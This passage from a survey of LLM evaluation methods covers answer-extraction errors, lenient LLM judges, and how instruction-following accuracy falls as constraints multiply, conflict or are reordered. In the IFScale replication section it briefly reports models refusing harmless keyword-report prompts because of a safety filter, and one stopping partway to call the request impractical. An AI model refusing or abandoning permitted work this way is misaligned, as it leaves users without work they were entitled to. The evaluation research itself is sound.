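Across all seven models, the judge's correlation on GPQA was much higher, at 0.90, but the difference between open and closed models could account for most of that. If the three closed models always took the top three places in the same order and the four open ones were ranked at random, the correlation would still average 0.82.

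The students' marks are more direct evidence of a real prompt effect. Gemma 2's answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 52% of the GPQA questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six benchmarks. For the other 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, the students accepted the model's answer under one template and rejected it under another, though Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that templates matter little. Rigid matching can't explain the changes, and neither can random sampling, because the models always chose the most probable token. Some of the changes may come from unclear replies, which the students were told to mark as wrong. The result still fits Brittlebench, where prompt effects made up over half of the variance on GPQA.

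Gemma 2's ARC-Challenge score barely changed between templates, even though its answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong. The score hid these switches because those in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The two methods in the multiple-choice comparison also differ in more than how they mark answers, because only the judge's verdict depends on what the model writes. On MATH, where both methods marked written solutions, the parser was as stable as the judge (rank correlation 0.96 for each). Rule-based scoring can therefore give stable results if the rules allow for different ways of writing the same answer.

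In the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues used option-probability scoring only for the open models, so its errors affected only their scores and could distort comparisons with closed models. When the judge scored the answers, Gemma 2 averaged 90% on ARC-Challenge and GPT-4o-mini averaged 94%. Comparing Gemma 2's worst option-probability score with GPT-4o-mini's judged score would widen the gap from 4 points to 69.

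### How often answer extraction fails

Extraction code searches a reply for patterns called regular expressions, or regexes. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often regex extraction fails. They gave 15 benchmarks to 36 open chat models and asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The table shows the percentage of replies from eight of the models in which the regex found no answer. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

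| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

The failure rate depends on the combination of model and task. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced a readable answer on MMLU but usually did on GSM8K. Larger models generally failed less often, but Llama 3 70B failed five times as often as the 8B version on MATH. The 2,048-token reply limit may have cut off some long solutions before the final line.

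To measure how much these failures lowered scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model mark every reply against the reference answer. People checked 3,212 of the marks and agreed with 97.5% of them. Compared with the large model's marks, the regex lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MATH by 73 points.

The code can read an answer and still mark it wrong when comparing it with the reference. For example, Falcon 3 7B correctly worked out that a squared length was 45 and wrote it after "Final answer:", but put it inside the commands for a boxed formula. The regex found the line, and the comparison failed because of the extra formatting. Such errors often lowered scores more than unreadable replies did. Qwen 3 32B lost 23.8 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and unreadable replies accounted for 0.5 of them. It fell almost 18 places on average in the ranking of 36 models, while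 Gemma 3 4B lost nothing and rose six places.

This weakens the case for a common shortcut, which is to use the regex first and a judge only when the regex finds nothing. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the regex alone agreed with the reference marks 88.8% of the time. Adding a small trained judge as a fallback raised this to 90.5%, and using that judge for every reply raised it to 97.7%. The fallback helps so little because the judge is never used on replies where the regex found an answer but scored it incorrectly.

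An evaluator who looks only at rank correlations can miss a parser's errors, because errors that lower all models' scores by similar amounts barely change the ranking. On MATH, conventional scoring lowered the scores of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Phi-4 by 28 or 29 points each, and their ranks changed by only a few positions.

Scoring by option probabilities avoids extraction but came with a larger drop in accuracy here. Averaged over the 36 models, MMLU accuracy was 39.9% with option probabilities and 62.0% when the models could reason before the final line. Part of that difference may come from the benefit of reasoning rather than from scoring error.

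### Separating unreadable answers from wrong ones

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the readability of replies separately from their accuracy. Mehta tested four open models on 200 items from each of seven question-answering benchmarks. Mehta put the same questions into five wrappers, or prompt templates, each specifying a different output format, such as a bare answer, JSON (a strict data format for software) or an answer between markers. Each model answered every item five times under every wrapper, which gave 140,000 replies.

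For a model m, a task t and a wrapper f, let A be the accuracy and P the parseability, meaning the share of replies from which the code can extract a valid answer. Mehta defines two ranges over the wrappers:

FSI(m, t) = max A(m, t, f) − min A(m, t, f)

PSI(m, t) = max P(m, t, f) − min P(m, t, f)

Suppose that with one wrapper the code can read 95% of a model's replies, and 76% of all replies are correct, while with another it can read 20%, and 16% of all replies are correct. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is then the 60-point difference in accuracy, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the 75-point difference in parseability. With both wrappers, 80% of the readable replies are correct, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from unreadable ones. If the second wrapper instead kept parseability at 95% but lowered accuracy to 56%, FSI would be 20 points and PSI zero, and accuracy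 would have dropped because more of the readable answers were wrong.

Averaged over the seven tasks, the ranges were as follows, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy range (FSI) | Parseability range (PSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Mehta found a correlation of 0.825 between accuracy and parseability across all combinations of model, task and wrapper. In a regression that controlled for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point rise in parseability was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Some of this relationship is built into the scoring, because an unreadable reply counts as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability. If 80% of a model's readable replies are correct and that rate stays the same, a 10-point rise in parseability adds 8 points of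 accuracy.

The ranges in this study are probably wider than in ordinary use. Replies were limited to 24 tokens, and one wrapper asked for reasoning before the answer, which would often use up that limit. The models were also fairly old. The share of unreadable replies can vary between studies even for the same model. Almost all of Phi-4's replies were unreadable under at least one wrapper in this study, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' regex extracted answers from at least 99% of its replies on every multiple-choice benchmark.

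Some wrappers raised accuracy even when the code could already read nearly all the replies, so parseability did not explain their whole effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows a simple way to test for such an effect. Models sorted documents into 16 categories using three prompts. The main analysis counted unreadable replies as errors, and Mistral 7B produced them on 2,771 of 38,377 documents. The researchers then dropped every document on which any prompt had produced an unreadable reply, and scored the rest again. Mistral 7B gained about three points with each prompt, but the prompts kept their order and the gap between the first two grew from 2.4 to 2.9 points. Unreadable replies therefore can't explain that gap. For a Qwen model, the gap between those two prompts shrank from 1.3 to 0.8 points, so unreadable replies explained part of it. Because the remaining documents may be easier,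 the comparison between prompts is more useful than the new scores.

### When a judge is too generous

An overly lenient judge can hide a real effect of the prompt. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces ManyIFEval, which extends IFEval to prompts with up to ten compatible constraints, all of which a program can check. The paper compares the program with a GPT-4o judge on prompt-level accuracy, the share of responses that meet every constraint in the prompt.

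| Constraints in the prompt | Program | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

When the number of constraints rose from five to ten, accuracy fell by 36 points when scored by the program but by only 16 points when scored by the judge. The judge's scores would make the longer prompt look much less harmful than it was.

With ten constraints, 78.7% of the responses broke at least one. To give a score of 0.657, the judge must have passed at least 56% of those responses. For five constraints, the same calculation gives 57%. The inflation grew because more responses contained a violation that the judge could miss. These figures don't show that the judge passed a larger share of such responses when prompts were longer.

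Judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are better but still miss violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,011 responses and established, mostly through human annotators, which constraints each one met. It used the F1 score to measure how well judges found the violated constraints. This score is high only if a judge catches most real violations and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, GPT-5.1 0.610 and the open model Qwen 2.5 72B 0.251, while people scored 0.744. On constraints that the response had met, all of them scored above 0.8. Judges did worse when an instruction contained more constraints and when stronger models had written the responses. They did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or suitability to a social situation, so a recent judge might narrow the gap that Harada and colleagues found. For a word count,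 though, a program is cheaper and gives the same verdict every time.

Judging whether an answer matches a reference is easier. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions. They varied the detail of the judge's prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 combinations. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the study treated the judges' shared verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

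Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency averaged 81% with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, and it varied even more between models. On items where nearly all the combinations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting correct ones. Two judges that err in these opposite ways on 3.5% of answers each could therefore produce scores up to 7 points apart. Gemini's leniency may partly reflect a bias toward Google models, since another Google model wrote the answers.

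The wording of the judge's prompt can also matter in other tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two responses under two equivalent judge prompts. The majority choice was the same under both prompts for eight of ten questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and choosing between two responses leaves more room for opinion than checking an answer against a reference.

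### Choosing a scorer

A judge that is given the reference answer is usually the best way to check whether an answer is right, because it can accept different ways of expressing the same answer, but it has to be capable enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with the reference marks on MMLU only 50% of the time, against 99% for Qwen 3 14B. Their own judge has only 210 million parameters but matched the 14B model on MMLU, because they had trained it for this task. A parser that recognises equivalent expressions can also work well for mathematics, provided the evaluator checks its accuracy as well as its stability.

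Code is well suited to checking constraints that can be defined exactly. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends it for word counts, JSON structure and required phrases, and recommends model judges only for qualities that code can't check, such as tone. The benchmark *LIFT* (2026) divides the work this way. Code checks whether a text uses the word "cards" three to six times, and a model judge decides whether it discusses the historical significance of a painting. The judge receives one constraint at a time, so it is less likely to overlook one than if it received a long list.

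A product that requires valid JSON needs both kinds of score. The program checks whether other software can use the reply, and the judge checks whether the answer in it is right.

People need to check both scorers, but this is still rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement. Having people score a random sample of replies from every model and every prompt shows how often the scorer errs, and whether it errs more often on a particular model or prompt. Replies deserve extra attention when a program and a judge disagree on them, or when two judges do. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, changing only the judge model reversed 36.5% of the verdicts on ambiguous items.

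People misread replies too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which a person and the judge disagreed, and found that the person had misread the reply in 19% of them and the judge in 17%. The largest group, a third of the cases, were answers that a marker could reasonably accept or reject. An audit therefore needs a second reader for disputed cases and a written rule for ambiguous answers.

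## How the number of instructions changes performance

The prompt for a customer-service assistant may require valid JSON, a word limit, a polite tone and no mention of competitors, all in one reply. The more constraints a prompt contains, the less often a model meets all of them. Part of that decline would occur even if adding constraints didn't make the model worse at meeting each one, because every constraint is another chance to fail. An evaluator has to separate this part from the decline that occurs because the model follows individual constraints less reliably.

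### Two measures and a baseline

Take m prompts with n constraints each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the reply to prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. Harada and colleagues use two measures:

Instruction-level accuracy = (1 / mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Prompt-level accuracy = (1 / m) Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₙ)

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the replies meet. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of replies that meet all their constraints. If three replies have four constraints each, and one meets all four while the other two meet three each, instruction-level accuracy is 10/12, or 83%, and prompt-level accuracy is 1/3, or 33%.

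Suppose a model meets each constraint independently with probability p. It then meets all n constraints with probability pⁿ, which at p = 0.95 is about 60% for ten constraints and 36% for twenty. To meet all ten in 90% of replies, it would need to meet each one about 99% of the time. A fall in prompt-level accuracy (the share of replies that meet every constraint) as constraints are added is therefore not evidence that they interfere with one another. Evidence of interference has to come from instruction-level accuracy (the share of individual constraints met), which would stay flat if each constraint were as easy to meet alongside others as alone.

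### One to ten constraints on the same task

ManyIFEval adds between one and ten compatible constraints to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. Each task stays the same as the number of constraints rises, so a harder topic can't explain the decline in performance. The scores here come from the checking program, not the lenient model judge.

The table compares the baseline with the reported results, in percent. Column p lists accuracy with one constraint, and column q lists instruction-level accuracy with ten.

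| Model | p | p¹⁰ | q | q¹⁰ | Replies meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 60 | 93 | 48 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 60 | 92 | 43 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 54 | 85 | 20 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 66 | 87 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95 | 60 | 75 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 14 | 72 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 11 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

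Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B each met a single constraint 95% of the time. If they had met each of ten constraints independently at that rate, they would have met all ten 60% of the time. Claude met all ten 48% of the time, and Qwen 2%. Most of Claude's decline is therefore explained by the larger number of constraints it had to meet at once, while most of Qwen's comes from meeting each constraint less often when there are nine others.

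This split is approximate because the mix of constraints changes with their number. Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-level accuracy rose from 82% with one constraint to 88% with two, which having more constraints to meet can't explain. Harada and colleagues accounted for the mix by measuring how often a model met each type of constraint alone, then multiplying the rates for the ten constraints in a prompt. The result differed from the actual prompt-level accuracy by 34 points on average across six models. The error fell to 2 points when they used the rates at which models met the same constraints alongside nine others. Constraints are harder to meet together, but failures are nearly independent once the calculation includes that added difficulty.

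When Harada and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of replies that met all ten constraints rose from 53% to 78%. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 went through the constraints one by one in its written reasoning before starting a blog post.

The decline is regular enough to predict from the count alone. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

P(all n met) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bn))

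where a and b are numbers estimated from a model's results, and b is negative when success falls with n. The curve was off by 2 points on average at ten constraints, even for combinations absent from the data used to fit it. About 500 replies, from 50 tasks at each count, were enough for stable estimates. Extrapolation is riskier. A curve fitted on up to nine constraints missed the result for ten by 3 points, but one fitted on up to five missed it by 15.

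### When one constraint causes most of the failures

In StyleMBPP, the same researchers' second benchmark, models must write short Python programs that follow up to six style rules. When given six rules, GPT-4o followed all of them in 68% of replies, close to the 69% implied by its instruction-level accuracy of 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed all six in only 1% of replies, compared with the 26% implied by its instruction-level accuracy of 80%.

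The difference comes from one rule, which limits lines to 79 characters. Claude followed it in 97% of replies when it was the only rule and in 2% when it came with the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. The pⁿ baseline treats all constraints as equally reliable, so it is far too optimistic when one of them nearly always fails. A likely cause of the failures is the rule that the file must include the MIT License notice. In its usual layout, the notice has a line of 78 characters, and adding a comment sign and a space in front makes it 80. If so, Claude could have followed both rules by breaking the line earlier, and the 1% is poor evidence about how many rules Claude can handle.

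Adding style rules hardly changed the share of programs that passed all their tests, so an evaluator who checked only whether the code worked would have missed the decline.

### Newer models and harder constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on combinations of up to 12 constraints. A program generated the prompts, rejected combinations that no reply could satisfy, and scored the replies. Many of the 36 constraint types are harder than those in ManyIFEval. For example, one bans a common letter, and another requires a sentence that correctly states its own number of words. When given only one constraint, the models failed to satisfy it in about 29% of replies.

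GPT-5.5's prompt-level accuracy fell below 50% at seven constraints and Claude Opus 4.7's at six. For 12 of the 15 models it happened at three or fewer. Averaged over all models, instruction-level accuracy with k constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint cut it by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve on one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 points. Exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs suffered about twice as much from each addition as constraints on vocabulary, such as including a given word. A model can include a word once and be done with it, but it has to keep a count right until the end.

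To find out whether particular constraints interfere with each other, Vasileva measured how often pairs of them failed together. The measure, φ, is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, and it averaged 0.07 over 601 pairs. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, so that one wrong sentence count broke both. Choosing constraints that go well together would therefore help little, and improvement would have to come from making the model more reliable on each constraint.

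A single model's success on one constraint is nearly independent of its success on the others, but this does not hold for results averaged over models. With eight constraints, the 15 models met 41% of single constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of replies, while independence would predict less than 0.1% (41% to the eighth power). The gap arises because strong models produce most of the complete successes. For example, if one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, their mean is 50%, which implies a 0.4% success rate for eight constraints, yet the first model alone meets all eight on 43% of prompts.

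Some of the weaker scores may also come from how replies were scored. Models had to put their answers between answer tags, and when the tags were missing, the code scored the whole reply, including any reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Leaving out the tags is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it can also make a model fail a word count that its answer alone would have met.

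Vasileva tried three remedies, on three models each. Telling the model to plan first made no difference. Letting it check and revise its answer added 11.5 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's prompt-level accuracy, 3.7 to GPT-5.5's and nothing to Claude Opus 4.7's. Allowing five attempts at each prompt and counting any success raised accuracy by at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, the gain would have been over 50 points, so a model that fails a combination of instructions once tends to fail it again.

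### Hundreds and thousands of keywords

A test can include many more instructions when they are all of the same simple kind. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. They took the words from company filings and tested 20 models, with five random selections of words at each count. The table shows instruction-level accuracy, the percentage of required words that appeared in the reports.

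| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Shape of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 98 | 85 | 69 | threshold |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 63 | threshold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 53 | linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 74 | 49 | linear |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 83 | 49 | 22 | 15 | exponential |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98 | 78 | 43 | 17 | 9 | exponential |
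| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54 | 27 | 9 | 7 | exponential |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns in how accuracy falls as instructions are added. Threshold models stay nearly perfect up to some count and then fall quickly. Linear models lose accuracy steadily, and exponential models fall steeply at first and level off near the bottom. These categories are loose, since GPT-4.1 is in the linear group but lost almost nothing over its first 100 keywords. The practical difference is still large. Llama 4 Scout and o3 would score the same on a test with ten keywords, but at 50 keywords Llama 4 Scout leaves out nearly half.

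Five runs per instruction count is a small sample. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored 92% at ten words, lower than its score at 50, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Four perfect runs and one of 60% would give those figures, so one bad run may explain the dip.

When given many keywords, the models mostly left words out instead of using a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Most reports remained coherent, according to a model judge. The main exceptions were from o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports. With 500 keywords, o3 produced about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. The researchers asked again whenever a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote an incoherent report, so the published accuracies leave out the worst responses.

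The limits that IFScale found in 2025 are out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models produced curves similar to those in the first test, within 3 points of their earlier scores at low word counts and within about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000.

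At higher counts the newer models failed in different ways:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words. It also refused many prompts outright, apparently because random words can add up to something that a safety filter treats as dangerous. Arize removed suspicious words and retried.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it often used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
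- GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, and then began to stop partway and explain that the request was impractical.

Only DeepSeek's failures seem to come mainly from losing track of instructions. Refusals and exhausted budgets also lower the score, but the remedy for those is a different filter or a larger budget. Arize describes its results as preliminary and made fewer than 100 calls to GPT-5.5, so the exact limits are uncertain, but the improvement is too large to be noise.

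GPT-5.5 handles 5,000 constraints in one test and fails half the time at seven in another. These results are less different than they look, because the first is instruction-level accuracy and the second is prompt-level accuracy. At 99% instruction-level accuracy, a report with 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 of them, so almost no report would meet every constraint. A model that meets each constraint 91% of the time would meet all seven in only about half of its responses. The kind of constraint also matters, since a required word can go anywhere in a report, while a ban on a letter affects every word. A claim that a model "can follow 2,000 instructions" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the type of instruction and the accuracy measure.

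The same arithmetic explains why perfect replies disappear so early in tests with many mixed rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found that by 80 rules, none of the five models tested produced a perfect reply. A model that met each rule 95% of the time would meet all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies.

### Measuring the load with identical rules

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that none of these tests isolates the number of instructions. All the instructions apply to the same text, so even when they are compatible, each new one leaves fewer acceptable replies and makes the others harder to follow. A fall in instruction-level accuracy may therefore reflect a harder task as well as a limit of the model. A person would also find it harder to fit 200 keywords into a coherent report than 20.

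Kutomanov's alternative is a task where adding a rule does not restrict how the model can apply the others. The model receives a meaningless sequence of nouns and a list of replacement rules, for example to change every "lake" to "stone". Each rule concerns a different word, and no replacement word triggers another rule. The task needs no knowledge or judgement. A program computes the one correct output and compares it with the reply word by word.

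Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, almost 3,000 word-replacement tasks with up to 256 rules each and about 640,000 words to replace in total. Kutomanov then used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text and several other factors. Instruction capacity is the number of rules at which that chance falls to a chosen level. For a 95% chance, the capacity was about 37 or 38 rules.

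Even in this task, difficulty depends on more than the number of rules. Capacity fell by half, to 18 or 19 rules, when every word in the text needed replacing. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them right when it had 64, although the second text was longer. Rules are evidently harder to follow when they apply at every step than when they apply occasionally. Accuracy also fell with longer texts and towards the end of long replies.

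The 95% again refers to single replacements. If each of 38 rules applied once and errors were independent, only 14% of the outputs would be entirely correct. The capacity also doesn't carry over to other kinds of instruction. On IFScale, GPT-4o mini included 94% of the keywords when given ten and 66% when given fifty. Kutomanov presents the measure as a common scale for comparing models, but there are results for only one model, so nobody can yet tell whether the measure ranks models in the same order as more ordinary tasks do.

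*AGENTIF*, which tests instructions written for AI agents in real applications, found that performance generally declines as instructions get longer or contain more constraints, and the two usually increase together. Kutomanov reports that these prompts contain 11.9 constraints on average and that even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time would fully follow about the same share of prompts.

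### Prompts that nobody could follow

Harada and colleagues removed contradictory constraints, as did Vasileva. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) kept them, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts for contradictions. They wrote 22 instructions that a program can check, covering format, length, vocabulary, structure, reasoning and content. They drew random sets of up to 20, added each set to requests for advice and measured the follow rate, another name for instruction-level accuracy.

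| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

All three models' performance also fell sharply on school maths and programming tasks, but their ranking changed. When given 20 instructions in programming, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of them, about as many as Claude and more than Gemini, which followed 34%. A ranking from the advice task would therefore mislead someone choosing a model for code.

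A single choice can break several instructions. In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and replied with 29 words of valid JSON. The reply met the JSON requirement and the 50-word limit, mentioned a year and used "therefore". It failed the other four instructions, which asked for a title of at most ten words on the first line, an "Assumptions" heading, a closing line beginning "Summary:" and only lowercase letters.

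By Anand and Chattaraj's own classification, only two of the four failures they blame on the JSON were unavoidable. JSON can't end in a separate summary line or contain a markdown heading. It can start with a short first line if the model spreads it over several lines, and it doesn't require capital letters. But the lowercase rule clashed with the capital S in "Summary:", so no reply could have met all eight instructions.

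The 22 instructions form 231 possible pairs, 15 of which are impossible to meet together. Nine of the 15 involve JSON, and another combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. A given pair appears in a random set of 20 instructions with probability (20/22) × (19/21), or 82%, so an average set contains about 12 impossible pairs. Many of these pairs share an instruction, so dropping that instruction resolves several conflicts. Given these conflicts, a perfect model could meet about 16.5 of the 20 instructions on average, a follow rate of 82%. The ceiling may be lower, because some groups of three or more instructions may be impossible to meet together even when every pair within them is possible.

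Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 8 of 20 instructions, and the prompt caused at least 3.5 of those misses. GPT-5-mini missed 16, so the same 3.5 account for a much smaller share of its misses.

When instructions conflict, a model can also get a higher follow rate by ignoring an important one. If a prompt contained all 22 instructions, a model that returned JSON could meet at most 12 of them, while one that ignored the JSON instruction could meet 18. Software that expects JSON couldn't use the second reply.

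The researchers also looked for pairs that a model could satisfy but didn't. For instructions A and B they calculated

interaction = P(A and B both met) − P(A) × P(B)

which is zero if the two are independent. Claude always produced exactly five bullet points when asked for only that, and always included an "Assumptions" section when asked for only that, but never managed both together. Listing the assumptions as bullets would take the total above five. About 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs failed significantly more often than expected. The published 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and so excludes the estimate itself, which makes the figure a rough one.

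Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline largely to such conflicts, but their data fit that explanation poorly for GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three models, which had the fewest conflicting pairs and the steepest fall. They acknowledge in an appendix that accumulation rather than more conflicts causes its collapse, which agrees with Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent.

### Recovering some of the loss by rewriting the prompt

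If a clearer prompt raises the follow rate, part of the original shortfall was an elicitation gap. Anand and Chattaraj tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, before any model used it. Sonnet grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped and noted which should take priority where two conflicted. The result was a numbered checklist that ended with a reminder to verify every item.

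Across sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the average follow rate rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini (95% interval 7.9 to 14.5) and by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's changed by −1.2 points (interval −4.7 to 2.2), which is not a reliable effect. A simpler significance test would have shown a significant drop for Claude, because it treats replies to the same rewritten prompt as independent evidence.

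Two control prompts help to identify why rewriting the prompt raised scores. One was longer but had no useful rewriting, and the other sorted the instructions by category without using a language model. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini scored 20% on the original prompt, 21% on each control and 32% on the rewritten version, so extra length and sorting can't explain its gain. Claude, which did the rewriting, also wasn't simply passing on its own solution. If it had been, it would have gained the most from the rewritten prompt, but it gained the least.

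The controls do not show which part of the rewriting helped. The merging, the priority notes, the checklist and the final reminder were all introduced together, and the reminder alone might account for some of the gain. The 11-point gain is also only over a random list, since there was no comparison with a prompt written by a competent person.

A smaller experiment with nine models from three developers showed a similar pattern. Each developer's smallest model gained between 6 and 9 points, while the largest models ranged from a 2-point loss for Claude Opus to a 4-point gain for GPT-5.5. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet had the largest loss, 6.7 points. The experiment covered only sets of 20 instructions and ran each model once. Chance can also exaggerate the pattern, because a model that happens to score low on the original prompt will tend to show a larger gain.

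A disorganised prompt can widen the measured gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. With 20 instructions, rewriting the prompt narrowed the gap between Claude and GPT-5-mini from 42 points to 24, partly because Claude's score fell. GPT-5-mini still missed two thirds of the instructions after the rewrite, and no rewording can make it possible to follow two incompatible instructions. Anand and Chattaraj propose a rewriter that would detect such pairs, drop the less important instruction and report what it dropped.

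## How order, placement and required output format change performance

Rewriting a long prompt changes many things at once. Other researchers have kept the questions or instructions the same and changed only their order, their place in the prompt or the required answer format.

### The same questions out of order

Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, tested whether models can work through a prompt out of its written order. Each prompt listed 10 to 300 numbered quiz questions, each followed by an instruction naming the question to answer next. In linear prompts this was always the next question in the list, while in jumping prompts it was a fixed number of places further on, wrapping round at the end. With five questions and a jump of two, the correct order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The model had to return only its answers, separated by commas, in the order it followed. As a baseline, each model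 also answered each question in a separate prompt. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

| Model | One question per prompt | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 30B (no reasoning) | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 4B (no reasoning) | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |

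Jaffe and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 72%. That figure is the drop in percentage points from one question per prompt to a jumping prompt, so it includes the effect of putting many questions into one prompt. Combining the questions lowered accuracy by about 28 to 56 points, and changing their order from linear to jumping lowered it by a further 13 to 43 points.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. In those cases the model produced the right answer but put it in the wrong position. The scoring compares the model's answers with the correct ones position by position, so a model that skips question 4 and answers everything else correctly can lose every point from there on. Early slips like this probably explain why gpt-oss-120b had a mean of 55% on linear prompts but a median of 76%, since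 each one can remove most of the points for a prompt.

In jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions. After that, models went back to questions they had already answered, decided too early that they had finished, or gave up. The system prompt told them never to analyse the task, which may have made it harder to keep track.

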